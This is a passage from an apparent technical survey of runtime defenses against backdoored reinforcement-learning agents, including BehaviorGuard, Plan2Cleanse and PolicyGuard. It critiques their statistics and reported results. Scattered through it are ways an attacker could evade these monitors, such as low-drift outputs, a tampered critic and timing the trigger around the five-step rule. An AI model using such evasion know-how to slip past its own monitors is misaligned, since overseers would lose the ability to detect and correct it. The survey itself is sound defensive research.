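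The critic's value estimate should fall when the trigger appears if the critic has learned from the true rewards. For instance, an attacker might train a policy to copy a losing player and then fit the critic to the actual scores. Such a critic could reveal the backdoor sooner than a check on the rewards themselves. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) compared the accumulated rewards of a normal agent and an agent whose backdoor had been activated in a two-player game. The backdoored agent's rewards fell behind, but the gap was a reliable sign of the backdoor only after about 40 steps. A critic that had learned what follows the trigger could lower its estimate on the first step.

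A value alarm would therefore need both an upper and a lower limit, and probably a limit on sudden changes. It would also need a critic the defender can trust. The agent doesn't use its critic to act, so an attacker who supplies both agent and critic can adjust the critic to give normal estimates in triggered states without affecting the backdoor.

The defender could train a new critic on clean play, using the returns that the policy earns. This leaves the policy unchanged and removes the attacker's control over the value estimate. But clean play doesn't include the trigger, so the new critic wouldn't learn to give a lava cross an unusual value. An unfamiliar patch might disturb its estimate by accident, but an in-distribution trigger probably would not. The supplied critic may have learned the trigger's effect, but the attacker could have tampered with its estimates.

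### Universal Trojan Signatures

Acharya, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning*, used value estimates to judge whether a policy contains a backdoor. They measured how sensitive an agent's outputs are to small changes in ordinary observations, so the trigger never has to appear.

A backdoor may distort how the agent evaluates clean states. A normal agent in a lava grid should become less inclined to go forward as the evidence of lava ahead increases. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoored agent that did not respond this way. It had learned that entering lava was sometimes worthwhile, which apparently affected its behavior toward lava in general.

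The method measures these responses with a Jacobian, which is a table of derivatives. If z_k is the score of action k and x_j is the j-th number in the observation, then each entry is

J_kj = ∂z_k / ∂x_j

For example, if raising x_j by 0.01 lowers the score for going forward by 0.05, the derivative is about −5. The critic's estimate also has derivatives, ∂V/∂x_j. An agent with three actions and 100 input numbers has 300 action derivatives and 100 value derivatives for each state.

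Acharya and colleagues calculated these derivatives and the entropy of the action probabilities over a set of clean states. They gave the results to a second neural network, which classified the agent as clean or backdoored. This classifier was a DeepSets network, whose output doesn't depend on the order of the states. They trained it on agents already labeled as clean or backdoored.

They tested the method in TrojAI, a US government research program that ran competitions for detecting backdoors. On the lava-grid agents from July 2023, the AUROC reached 99% when the method sampled enough clean states over long episodes. On the August 2023 agents, which used a randomized lava grid, it was still 98% without any tuning for the new environment. This transfer between two related grids is evidence that the method was not just fitted to one map.

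This 98% measures how well the method separates backdoored agents from clean ones, whereas the activation detector's 0.98 comes from comparing episodes of the same agent, so the two figures are not comparable. Correctly classifying an agent could help a buyer decide whether to use it, but it would not identify the step on which an attack begins.

The method also requires many agents. Vyas and colleagues note that TrojAI provided 300 for training and testing, and they consider training that many impractical for someone who has bought a single driving policy. The activation detector needs only that policy and some clean episodes. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) finds and removes backdoors using a clean environment and no knowledge of the attack. Like Universal Trojan Signatures, it examines a policy rather than raising an alarm during a running episode.

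### Temporal-difference error as an alarm

A natural way to turn a critic into a running alarm is to check whether each new estimate agrees with the previous one. The temporal-difference error measures the disagreement:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward for the latest step. If the previous estimate was accurate and nothing unexpected happened, the error should be close to zero. Suppose the agent in the lava grid receives no reward on a step, its previous estimate was 0.90, and γ is 0.99. If the new estimate is 0.91, the error is about 0.001. If a cross comes into view and raises the new estimate to 0.98, the error is about 0.070.

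The defender can calculate the error as soon as the new observation arrives, before the agent acts on it. However, the calculation requires the latest reward, which many deployed agents don't receive. Harmless surprises also produce large errors. An agent that turns and sees the gap in the lava for the first time may expect a higher return, as it might when it sees a trigger. A trigger that stays in view is also hard to detect, because consecutive value estimates may agree after the first step.

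*DeepADMR* (2023) uses this kind of alarm in mobile ad hoc networks, where wireless devices pass messages to one another without fixed equipment. It computes the temporal-difference error in real time with a value network and treats a large error as a sign that something unexpected has happened, because training should have made the error small under normal conditions. The paper covers anomalies in network routing, though, and does not test backdoored policies.

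No published work appears to have tested a critic's value estimates or temporal-difference error as a live alarm for backdoor triggers. Research on backdoors has used actual returns in other ways. For example, Chen and colleagues search a simulator for sequences of opponent actions that lower the agent's return, and treat any such sequence as a trigger. Yu and colleagues' 2026 comparison of BehaviorGuard with seven other defenses included neither a value alarm nor the activation detector.

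## Detecting and correcting shifts in the action distribution, 2026

A defender can check the policy's output even when a trigger leaves the activations and the value estimate looking normal. BehaviorGuard (Yu et al., IJCAI 2026) monitors only that output. It compares the policy's action probabilities with those from clean runs and replaces some of the agent's actions when the probabilities stay unusual for several steps. It doesn't need the network's weights or any knowledge of the trigger. Plan2Cleanse (Chen et al., May 2026) also replaces actions, but it watches for dangerous moves by an opponent and finds each replacement by searching a simulator.

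### A drift score for each step

BehaviorGuard starts from clean runs, which supply the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of the probability of each action k. During deployment, it gives every step a drift score:

BDSₜ = ½ Σₖ ((pₜₖ − μₖ) / (σₖ + ε))²

Here pₜₖ is the probability of action k at step t, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose an agent has three actions whose probabilities have clean means of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. An ordinary output of (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) scores ½(0.25 + 0 + 1), or about 0.6. A triggered output of (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) scores ½(20.25 + 6.25 + 196), or about 111. Most of the second score comes from the third action, whose probability is 14 standard deviations above its mean.

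Each squared term averages 1 over the clean data, so the average clean score is half the number of actions, or 1.5 here. An untargeted backdoor, which STRIP would probably miss, can also produce a high score; for example, equal probabilities of one third would score 5.0.

The score uses one mean and one standard deviation per action for the whole game, so it doesn't measure whether an action suits the current state. For example, an agent might always give its chosen action a probability of 1, and go left on 60% of clean steps, go right on 30% and stay put on 10%. These actions score about 0.6, 2.0 and 5.5. The highest score occurs on 10% of clean steps, so a threshold at the 95th percentile is also about 5.5, and no action can exceed it. A trigger could make this agent stay put in every state without raising an alarm.

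The method works better when clean probabilities are usually spread over several actions, because near-certainty is then unusual. This may be true of the TrojDRL agents. Kiourti and colleagues found that a normal agent almost always spread its actions over several choices, while the targeted backdoors produced one action nearly every time.

An attacker could also aim for a less extreme output. BehaviorGuard always executes the most probable action, so a small shift in the probabilities can change which action the agent takes. With the means above, an output of (0.39, 0.41, 0.20) scores 1.2, less than the clean average, but switches the agent from the first action to the second. Yu and colleagues leave attackers who deliberately minimize drift to future work.

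### A combined score for a whole run

To judge a whole run, BehaviorGuard estimates how common each drift score is. It uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve at every observed score and averages the curves:

f(x) = (1/Nh) Σᵢ K((x − BDSᵢ)/h)

N is the number of scores, K is the bell curve and h sets its width. The "tail statistic" is the share of steps whose density is below a threshold. Yu and colleagues set this threshold at the 5th percentile of the densities in clean runs, so about 5% of clean steps fall in the tail.

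BehaviorGuard then expresses the run's average drift and its tail statistic as numbers of standard deviations above their clean averages, and combines them:

score = (z_drift + z_tail) / √2

Suppose that across clean runs, average drift has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and tail share has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A run with an average drift of 2.1 and a tail share of 8% is three standard deviations above the mean on both, so its combined score is 6/√2, or about 4.2. The alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of the combined score in clean runs, so about one clean run in twenty will exceed it.

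The published algorithm calculates the density from the scores of the run under test, so the tail statistic can miss a long attack. With a bell curve of width 1 and a run of 1,000 steps, a single triggered step that scores 111 has a density of 0.0004. If 500 steps score 111, the density is about 0.2 and the triggered scores no longer look rare, although the average drift would still rise sharply.

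### Replacing the action

The combined score isn't available until the run is over, so the correction relies on the scores of single steps. BehaviorGuard flags a step if its drift exceeds the 95th percentile for clean steps. Whenever the last five steps are all flagged, it has a 0.5 probability of replacing the policy's action with a stored one.

The stored actions form a list with one entry per time step. The entry for step 200, for example, is the action the agent took most often at step 200 of the clean runs. If an episode outlasts the list, BehaviorGuard returns to the first entry. Yu and colleagues compare the idea to shielding, an earlier technique in which a monitor blocks unsafe actions.

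When agents cooperate, BehaviorGuard uses the whole team's flags to determine when to start replacing actions. It may then replace any member's action, because one compromised agent can ruin the team's coordination. In competitive games, it corrects only the victim's actions.

### Returns with and without the defense

Yu and colleagues tested BehaviorGuard on four Atari games with TrojDRL backdoors, three contests between simulated robots with the backdoors of Wang and colleagues, and two cooperative teams, trained with the algorithms QMIX and COMA, in which a visual texture was the trigger. The Atari results are average scores and the others are win rates, each over 1,000 episodes:

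| Test | Clean, no defense | Clean, defended | Triggered, no defense | Triggered, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 | 465.2 | 33.1 | 517.8 |
| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 775.1 | 114.1 | 783.2 |
| Seaquest | 1,662.8 | 1,672.8 | 141.2 | 1,656.1 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 18.5 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7% | 51.0% | 18.3% | 47.8% |
| Sumo | 33.0% | 33.3% | 15.9% | 36.6% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 49.4% | 18.8% | 49.7% |
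| Team trained with QMIX | 99.1% | 98.5% | 21.9% | 96.9% |
| Team trained with COMA | 95.1% | 95.3% | 35.7% | 94.2% |

BehaviorGuard recovered at least 97% of the lost performance in every test and lost at most 0.6 percentage points in clean play, a much better trade-off than the projection achieved in the same experiments. SHINE, which reconstructs the trigger and then retrains the policy, scored higher than BehaviorGuard in triggered Breakout and Space Invaders. STRIP, an older method, also scored slightly higher in triggered Space Invaders, at 796.2, but was well behind BehaviorGuard on the cooperative teams.

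BehaviorGuard had a clearer advantage against newer attacks. The following table gives the mitigation rate, where 1 means full recovery. "Ordinary" is the average of the nine tests above. The reward-constrained attack, by Rathbun and colleagues, keeps altered rewards within the normal range. The sequential triggers unfold over several steps.

| Attack | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
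| Ordinary | 0.883 | 1.074 | 1.054 |
| Reward-constrained | 0.641 | 0.722 | 1.090 |
| Sequential, single agent | 0.737 | 0.875 | 0.981 |
| Sequential, cooperative | 0.817 | 0.840 | 0.953 |

BIRD and SHINE have to reconstruct the trigger, which is harder when the trigger unfolds over time or produces no unusual rewards. BehaviorGuard doesn't require information about what the trigger looks like.

BehaviorGuard also takes little time to run. Calibration took 18.8 minutes, and 1,000 episodes took 16.2 minutes with the defense, compared with 13.8 minutes without it. BIRD needed about 80 minutes of preparation and SHINE 6.75 hours, but neither slowed the agent afterwards. At these rates, BIRD would take less total time than BehaviorGuard after about 25,000 episodes.

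Setting the probability of replacing an action between 0.25 and 0.5 clearly helped, and higher values added little. A short window of flagged steps caused premature corrections, while a long one let the attack continue. Larger patches made no consistent difference except in Space Invaders, where the defended score fell from 783.2 with a 3×3 patch to 651.8 with a 5×5 one.

Another test covered quantile settings of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.995. The main Breakout result, 517.8, matches the result at 0.97, although the method specifies 0.95, which gave 508.9. In all four games, the main result equals the best result from the four settings. The differences are at most about 6%, too small to change the overall conclusion.

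### Triggered runs or backdoored policies

Yu and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.90 for every Atari game, but it is unclear which two classes the detector was separating. They introduce the test as a check on whether BehaviorGuard can identify trigger activations, then describe the result as separating clean policies from backdoored ones. Identifying activations would be useful during an attack, while separating policies would be useful before deployment and would support their more ambitious claim that a backdoor shifts the action probabilities even when no trigger is present.

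A defender would have trouble using such a shift. The means and standard deviations must be estimated from a policy's runs, and the defender usually has only the suspect policy. If they are estimated from its clean runs, the baseline already includes any permanent shift, which then can't count as a deviation. A defender who has a separate, trustworthy policy could use its runs, but could perhaps deploy that policy instead. Honestly trained policies may also assign different probabilities to the same actions, so the test would need to compare several of them to show that the shift comes from the backdoor.

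One of the competitive tests clearly measured detection per episode, comparing 1,000 clean with 1,000 triggered episodes in each game. With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean episodes, the full multi-agent version of BehaviorGuard caught 92% of triggered episodes in You Shall Not Pass, 88% in Sumo and 90% in Run to Goal. These figures cover whole episodes, so they don't show how soon BehaviorGuard would raise an alarm.

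### The reversed shift in competitive games

In Breakout, a clean policy's drift scores cluster tightly, while a backdoored policy's are more spread out. In Sumo, the clean policy's scores are spread out and the backdoored policy's are unusually concentrated. Yu and colleagues explain that a clean Sumo policy varies its behavior widely because it has to respond to an opponent, while the backdoor imposes a fixed strategy.

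Wang and colleagues recorded a winning policy and one trained to lose quickly, then trained a single victim network to imitate both. If the clean policies in the comparison learned by reinforcement, the training method could also explain part of the difference. A network trained to imitate only the winning policy would be a suitable control.

Whatever its cause, the reversal is a problem for a detector that raises an alarm only when a score is too high. If a trigger makes the policy's behavior more uniform, the average drift and the tail statistic could both fall. For games with several agents, Yu and colleagues therefore added a third measure, the "density change rate." It is the average change in density from one step to the next:

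DCR = average of |f(BDSₜ) − f(BDSₜ₋₁)|

This measure can rise when the scores become more concentrated. If all the drift scores fall within half their former range, the densities roughly double, and so do the differences between them.

| Detector | AUROC in three competitive games | Triggered episodes caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Drift and tail only | 0.80–0.84 | 45–52% |
| Density change rate only | 0.90–0.93 | 72–78% |
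| All three measures | 0.96–0.98 | 88–92% |

Despite the reversal, the original measures still performed well above chance. But the new measure alone did better than both of them together, which suggests that a single-agent detector can't simply be carried over to a competitive game.

How BehaviorGuard works in these games is also partly unexplained. The drift score requires a list of action probabilities, but the simulated robots have continuous actions, such as how hard to turn each joint. Yu and colleagues describe the competitive tests as continuous, yet they list an extension to continuous actions as future work. The published correction procedure uses only step-by-step drift, yet adding the density change rate raised the defended win rate in You Shall Not Pass from 34% to 50%. Anyone reproducing these results would need to find out how the code handles continuous actions and the density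 change rate.

### Damage before the fifth flag

The five-step rule lets the first four triggered actions through. From the fifth step on, each action has a 50% chance of being replaced, so an average of five backdoor actions go ahead before the first correction. In a 20-step attack with every step flagged, the agent carries out about 12 of the attacker's actions.

Some tasks leave enough time to detect and correct a shift before the agent fails. In the Breakout tests by Kiourti and colleagues, the agent lost a life after an average of 20 to 26 triggered steps, about the time between two hits of the ball on the paddle. The standard deviations were 12 to 14 steps, so some failures came much sooner. An attacker who waited until the ball was close to the paddle might need only a few steps. The robots that Wang and colleagues trained to lose quickly took an average of 40 steps to fail in Sumo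 and up to 223 in Run to Goal with ants, so a delay of five steps is relatively short.

In other tasks, the delay lets the attack succeed. In the toy example by Bharti and colleagues, one false observation is enough to trap the agent for good, and BehaviorGuard would never act. An attacker who knows the rule can also evade it by repeatedly showing the trigger for four steps and hiding it on the fifth. As long as the fifth output looks normal, the agent takes the attacker's action on 80% of steps without being corrected.

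Waiting prevents some unnecessary corrections. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) describes a monitor that intervenes when a robot's movement stalls late in a task. In 400 test episodes run without intervention, the monitor flagged all 208 failures, but it also flagged 18% of the successful episodes, in which the robot recovered by itself. The study doesn't involve backdoors, but designers of runtime defenses face the same choice between acting early and leaving the agent alone.

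### Can a stored action fit the situation?

BehaviorGuard looks up the replacement action by time step alone. At step 500 of Breakout, the ball may be on the left in one game and on the right in another, but the stored action is the same in both. Suppose the agent went left at that step in 40% of clean games, right in 35% and stayed put in 25%. The stored action would be "left," which differs from the policy's choice in 60% of those games.

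Atari is an unusually favorable setting for such a list. In the original version of the standard Atari test software, a game always starts in the same state, and the same actions always have the same results. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) tested an algorithm called the Brute, which exploits this by following the best sequence of moves it has found so far. In Space Invaders it averaged 1,432 points, compared with 673 for DQN, a well-known deep reinforcement learning agent. When the game was changed to have a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of using the new one, the Brute's score fell to 148, while DQN's was almost unchanged at 687.

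The games in the BehaviorGuard tests were probably not identical. Clean Breakout scores had a standard deviation of about 125 points, and the backdoor's first few actions would also change the course of the game. These differences make the reported recovery hard to explain. If the trigger is always on the screen and every step is flagged, then after the fourth step half of the agent's actions come from the backdoor and half from the list. Neither half depends on where the ball is, yet the defended agent scored more than the original did in clean play.

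The trigger may have appeared only part of the time, leaving the policy in control for most of the game. Yu and colleagues don't report how often it appeared or how many actions they replaced. Interrupting the backdoor may also matter more than the choice of replacement, but they don't test this by comparing the stored actions with random ones.

The paper acknowledges that the list is a simple correction, and that both the list and the clean statistics may need recalibration when the agent meets new opponents. In a self-driving car, for example, the most common action 30 seconds into a journey does not take into account whether there is a pedestrian in front of the car now.

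### Choosing a replacement by search

Plan2Cleanse picks a replacement action that fits the agent's actual situation. Before deployment, it searches a simulator for opponent actions that make the agent fail, and marks a region around each of these actions as dangerous. The region contains every action closer to that dangerous action than to any other action the search tried from the same state. Plan2Cleanse also marks the states that led up to the failure, so it can intervene before the trigger is complete.

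During deployment, Plan2Cleanse checks whether the opponent's latest action falls in a dangerous region. If it does, Plan2Cleanse runs a short tree search from the current state; otherwise, the policy acts as usual. In the contests between humanoid robots, the search simulates 500 futures of a few steps each. The first follows the backdoored policy exactly. The others add small random changes to the policy's actions for the first few steps, then let the policy continue unaltered. Plan2Cleanse adds up the discounted rewards in each future and carries out the first action of the one with the highest total.

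The policy's own action is always among the candidates, so a false alarm does little harm beyond using computing time, provided that the simulator is accurate. For example, an innocent opponent who happens to stand still might start a search, but the search can keep the original action.

The search must look far enough ahead to find the better action. In Bharti and colleagues' toy example, going right is worth 1 in total. With γ = 0.99, going left is worth 0.99 after two steps but 1.97 after three, so a search of one or two steps would wrongly choose right, as the backdoor does. In the humanoid contest, Chen and colleagues found that performance leveled off once the search looked four steps ahead.

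The random changes have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the right action differs from the backdoor's by 1.0, or ten standard deviations, the search is very unlikely to try it. The method therefore works best when a small correction is enough to keep the agent on course.

### What the search recovered

In Run to Goal with humanoid robots, Plan2Cleanse, which looks ahead in a simulator, raised the backdoored agent's win rate against an opponent using the trigger from 34.7% to 53.3%. PolicyCleanse, which retrains the agent, reached 39.7%. An agent without a backdoor won only 47.0%, so Plan2Cleanse's search did more than cancel the trigger. Chen and colleagues say that it also stabilized the robot's movements. Such a search would probably help many agents, even those without a backdoor, and running it on the clean agent would show how much of the gain comes from this general benefit. With four-legged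 robots, Plan2Cleanse did worse than PolicyCleanse, reaching 31.3% against 40.3%.

In a simulated mobile network, the defense kept the average data rate above 11.5 gigabytes per second, close to the clean policy's 12.1. Two Atari tests used shortened games, with the trigger on 25% of steps in Pong and 20% in Breakout:

| Game | Clean, no defense | Triggered, no defense | Triggered, Plan2Cleanse | Triggered, projection |
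|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.000 | 0.033 | 0.950 | 0.973 |
| Breakout | 22.93 | 16.25 | 20.50 | 21.46 |

Plan2Cleanse recovered 95% of the loss in Pong and 64% in Breakout. It left clean scores unchanged because it ran no search without a trigger. The projection did slightly better than Plan2Cleanse in triggered play and lost 6% of the clean score in Breakout, far less than in Yu and colleagues' tests. The projection's results were identical with and without the trigger, including the standard deviations. That could happen if the projection removed the patch completely and both tests used the same random seeds, or if the table lists one set of results twice.

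### Delays, simulators and missed triggers

Each correction takes about 2,000 simulated steps in the humanoid contest and between 600 and 1,000 in the Atari games. Chen and colleagues don't report how long the corrections take, but at 0.1 milliseconds per step, a humanoid correction would take 200 milliseconds. A robot that acts 20 times a second has only 50 milliseconds per action.

The mobile network needs only about 50, and Chen and colleagues measured an average delay of 26.1 milliseconds on a desktop computer. They describe this as well within the limits for network controllers, which act every 10 milliseconds to 1 second. That is true for most of the range, but a controller that acts every 10 milliseconds would miss two decisions during the delay.

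The simulator has to reproduce the current state, predict the effects of each action and include a plausible opponent. Chen and colleagues argue that short searches can tolerate moderate errors. The offline trigger search remained reliable when they tested it with noisy rewards, but they didn't test whether the online search still chooses good actions when the simulator's physics is wrong.

The defense also can't respond to a trigger that the offline search missed, so the policy would carry out the attacker's action. The search found at least one working trigger in 99.7% of trials with humanoid robots, but in only 73.5% with the network backdoors that were hardest to activate. Even when it found one, it could have missed others. BehaviorGuard doesn't need a list of triggers because it reacts to any sufficiently unusual output.

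Plan2Cleanse and BehaviorGuard also differ in when they stop intervening after the trigger disappears. The backdoored agents in Wang and colleagues' work remember a brief trigger and keep failing afterwards. *TrojanWorld* (2026) reports a similar effect in agents that plan with a learned model of the environment. Their internal state continued to favor the attacker's action after the trigger was gone. Replacing an action doesn't erase this memory. Plan2Cleanse returns control to the policy when the opponent's actions no longer look dangerous, which may be too early, while BehaviorGuard can keep replacing actions as long as the policy's output remains unusual.

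## Scoring single steps by a model's uncertainty, 2026

PolicyGuard, which Guo and Huang presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses only the agent's observations and actions at runtime. Unlike BehaviorGuard, it doesn't need the policy's action probabilities, and unlike Plan2Cleanse, it doesn't need a simulator. It scores each step by how unfamiliar the observation and action are, given the steps before them. In principle, it can therefore flag an action that is common in the game as a whole but odd in the current situation, which BehaviorGuard's drift score would miss.

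The score comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each of its predictions.

### Uncertainty far from the data

A Gaussian process predicts an unknown function from some of its values. It treats the function's values at any set of points as jointly normally distributed. A formula called the kernel gives the covariance between the values at two points, and so determines how much one value reveals about the other. PolicyGuard uses the squared-exponential kernel, which in one dimension and with a length scale of 1 is

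k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2)

The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains at a point x once the model has its data:

s²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀK⁻¹k

Here k is the list of kernel values between x and the known points, and K is the matrix of kernel values among the known points. With a single known point x₁, the formula reduces to 1 − k(x, x₁)².

Suppose one number x describes each step of a game, such as the distance between the ball and the paddle, and the defender has recorded one clean step at x = 0. The variance at other points is then:

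| New step at x | Kernel value | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

If the defender records a second clean step at x = 1, the variance at x = 0.5 falls from 0.22 to 0.03, but the variance at x = 3 falls only from 1.00 to 0.97. A detector could therefore treat high variance as a sign that a step is unlike clean play. The variance levels off at 1, so the detector can't use it to tell a step that is far from the data from one that is extremely far.

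One known point leaves a lot of uncertainty about a new one, even when the two are very similar. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Introduction to Gaussian Processes*, the kernel value is 0.9 and the variance is still 0.19. *A Visual Exploration of Gaussian Processes* (2019) notes that the posterior variance doesn't depend on the values observed at the known points. In the example, the variance therefore depends on whether the defender recorded a step at x = 0, but not on the reward that followed.

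### Scoring an unfinished episode

PolicyGuard's model comes from a method for explaining an agent's behavior. In *EDGE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues used the model to find the steps of an episode that contributed most to the final reward. PolicyGuard uses the model's uncertainty instead of its explanations.

The defender first runs an agent in a clean environment and records the observations, actions and final reward of each episode. A neural network compresses each observation. A recurrent network then combines the compressed observation with the action and its memory of the earlier steps:

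hₜ = GRU([zₜ, aₜ], hₜ₋₁)

Here zₜ is the compressed observation, aₜ is the action, and GRU (gated recurrent unit) is the type of recurrent network. After the last step, another small network turns the final h into a summary, e, of the whole episode.

The Gaussian process adds two functions, one that compares steps by their h and one that compares episodes by their e. A weighted sum of its outputs over all steps predicts the final reward. Training adjusts the networks, the kernels and the weights together to improve this prediction. The rewards therefore affect the uncertainty indirectly, by changing which steps the model treats as similar.

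Guo and Huang used 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps, or as many as 4 million steps. An exact Gaussian process would need a matrix with 4 million rows and columns, so PolicyGuard summarizes the data with a small set of learned "inducing points." Guo and Huang give their number as 600 in one place and 100 in another. The uncertainty score of a step is

U = k(x, x) − kᵀK⁻¹k + kᵀK⁻¹SK⁻¹k

where k and K now refer to the inducing points instead of the recorded steps. The last term adds the uncertainty that remains about the function at the inducing points themselves, with covariance S.

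The summary e isn't available during deployment because it depends on steps that haven't happened yet. PolicyGuard replaces the missing steps with the endings of stored clean episodes. At step 50, for example, it joins the agent's actual first 50 steps to steps 51 to 200 of a stored episode. It repeats this with many stored episodes, calculates the variance at step 50 for each, and takes the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results). Performance leveled off at about 64 endings and was noticeably worse with fewer.

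The attached endings affect the score only through e, because hₜ depends only on what has happened so far. They also fit badly with the steps before them, since the ball may jump from the left at step 50 to the right at step 51. This happens in clean and triggered episodes, so it may add uncertainty to both without helping to tell them apart. Guo and Huang don't test scoring steps from hₜ alone, which would show whether the endings are worth the extra computation.

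### The variance bound and the detection theorem

The first theorem explains why clean steps should have low scores. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves*, proved a limit on the variance at a point that depends on how much data lies nearby. Let n be the number of recorded points within a distance ρ, σ² the variance of the noise in the data, and L the limit on how fast the kernel changes with distance. If the kernel is scaled so that k(x, x) = 1, then for any ρ up to 1/L,

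variance ≤ (n(4Lρ − L²ρ²) + σ²) / (n(1 + 2Lρ) + σ²)

For the kernel in the example, L is about 0.61. With σ² = 0.1 and 100 recorded points within a distance of 0.1, the variance is at most 0.21. The same paper gives a tighter bound, 0.01, for kernels that depend only on the distance between points and decrease as it grows.

As the data grow, the variance goes to zero if the radius can shrink to zero while the number of points inside it grows without limit. Guo and Huang conclude from this corollary that a defender can make the uncertainty of any benign step arbitrarily small by collecting enough clean episodes.

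That conclusion is too strong for PolicyGuard, because Lederer and colleagues proved their result for an exact Gaussian process. With a fixed number of inducing points, a step far from all of them keeps a high variance however many episodes the defender records. The defender also needs far more data as the number of dimensions grows. Halving the radius while keeping the same number of points inside it takes about 2ᵈ times as much data in d dimensions, or about 1,000 times as much in ten. PolicyGuard's recurrent network describes each Atari step with 256 numbers, although clean play probably varies in far fewer ways.

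The bound also says nothing about triggered steps. Guo and Huang address those in a second theorem, which states that the expected score of a triggered step is higher than that of a benign one:

E[U(triggered)] > E[U(benign)]

The theorem establishes which average score is higher, but it doesn't give an error rate. Suppose benign scores average 0.030 and triggered scores 0.031, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.010. The theorem's conclusion holds, but the AUROC is only about 0.53, so the detector would be almost useless.

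The theorem also assumes most of what a defender would want it to prove. Its main condition is that a triggered step lies farther from its nearest inducing point than a benign step does, by at least some fixed distance, so the trigger must already look unfamiliar to the model. As evidence, Guo and Huang plot the encoded steps in two dimensions, where the triggered ones form separate clusters. They made the plot with t-SNE, which keeps similar points together but distorts the distances between groups, so the plot can't confirm a condition about distance.

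Even with this condition, the proof wrongly assumes that a step farther from every inducing point always has a higher variance. Suppose two inducing points have a kernel value of 0.9 with each other, and the function's values at both points are known exactly. A benign step with kernel values of 0.80 and 0.80 has a variance of 0.33. A triggered step with kernel values of 0.79 and 0.60 is farther from both points, but its variance is only 0.31. This happens because two nearby known values also give information about the function's slope, which helps to predict the function in some directions more than others. Support for PolicyGuard therefore has to come from its experiments.

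### Testing the first four triggered steps

Guo and Huang used seven games. In Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, they followed the TrojDRL scheme, with a 3×3 patch of random pixels as the trigger. In You Shall Not Pass, Sumo and two versions of Run to Goal, the trigger was an opponent's sequence of actions. The test set contained 10,000 observation-action pairs, half from benign behavior and half from backdoor behavior.

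The triggered half came only from the first four steps after each trigger appeared. Guo and Huang chose these steps because their agents usually needed at least seven bad steps in a row to fail in the Atari games, and at least ten in the robot contests. BehaviorGuard always lets these four steps through, so detecting the trigger during them would fill a gap.

The timing of the triggers may have made the test easier. The trigger had a 20% chance of starting at each step and then stayed on until the end of the game. About 99% of triggers would start within the first 21 steps, so nearly all the triggered pairs come from the opening of an episode. Guo and Huang describe the pairs as randomly sampled and don't mention matching the benign ones by time. If the benign pairs came from whole episodes, a detector with a memory of earlier steps could do better than chance just by separating early steps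 from late ones.

### Learned backdoors and separate rules

Guo and Huang tested two versions of each attack. In the first, the policy network learned the backdoor during training. In the second, which they call "hard-coded," the network was clean, but the program around it switched to a separate, failing policy when the trigger appeared.

These are the average AUROCs for single steps:

| Method | Patch, learned | Patch, separate rule | Opponent, learned | Opponent, separate rule |
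|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.714 | 0.500 | – | – |
| STRIP | 0.900 | 0.482 | – | – |
| SCALE-UP | 0.841 | 0.476 | – | – |
| PolicyCleanse | – | – | 0.718 | 0.503 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.826 | 0.796 | 0.810 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.868 | 0.859 | 0.878 |

SCALE-UP multiplies the brightness of an image by several factors and checks whether the output stays the same. Guo and Huang replaced Neural Cleanse for the separate rules with a black-box version called B3D.

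STRIP was the best method against learned patches and beat PolicyGuard in all three Atari games. But it needs the action probabilities, and it did no better than chance against the separate rules. Guo and Huang say that methods based on gradients or optimization fail there because the backdoor is outside the network. That explanation fits Neural Cleanse but not STRIP, which only blends images and measures entropy. More likely, blending fades the patch too much to trigger the rule, so the clean policy handles every blended copy. If so, STRIP might still detect a rule that a faded patch can trigger.

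PolicyGuard's scores barely changed between the two versions because it doesn't depend on how the agent produces its actions. The same was true of SHINE, which also uses the model from EDGE. PolicyGuard had the higher average in all four columns, though SHINE did slightly better against the learned backdoor in Run to Goal with ants (0.781 to 0.766). The comparison table doesn't show how much the results varied between training runs, so differences this small are hard to judge.

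Guo and Huang also used SHINE for a task it wasn't designed for. *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the method a "postmortem" defense because it looks for the trigger in episodes that the agent has already failed. On one graphics processor, finding the trigger took 12 hours and retraining the agent took five. Guo and Huang used only the part of SHINE that picks out suspicious steps, and they gave it the complete episode first. It therefore had more information than PolicyGuard, but its results would come too late to stop an attack in progress.

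SHINE can work without a clean environment. Yuan and colleagues designed it for an environment that the attacker can also access, although Guo and Huang list it among the defenses that need a clean one. In Pong, it accurately recovered the trigger from 20 failed episodes and 180 successful ones. An operator who can't guarantee clean data but can tolerate a few failures might prefer SHINE.

PolicyGuard also worked about equally well with patches from 3×3 to 6×6 pixels and with opponent triggers lasting 5 to 20 steps. For Run to Goal with ants, Guo and Huang report AUROCs above 0.85 at every trigger length. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the main comparison, where the AUROCs for the same game are 0.766 for the learned backdoor and 0.827 for the separate rule.

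### Whose behavior counts as normal

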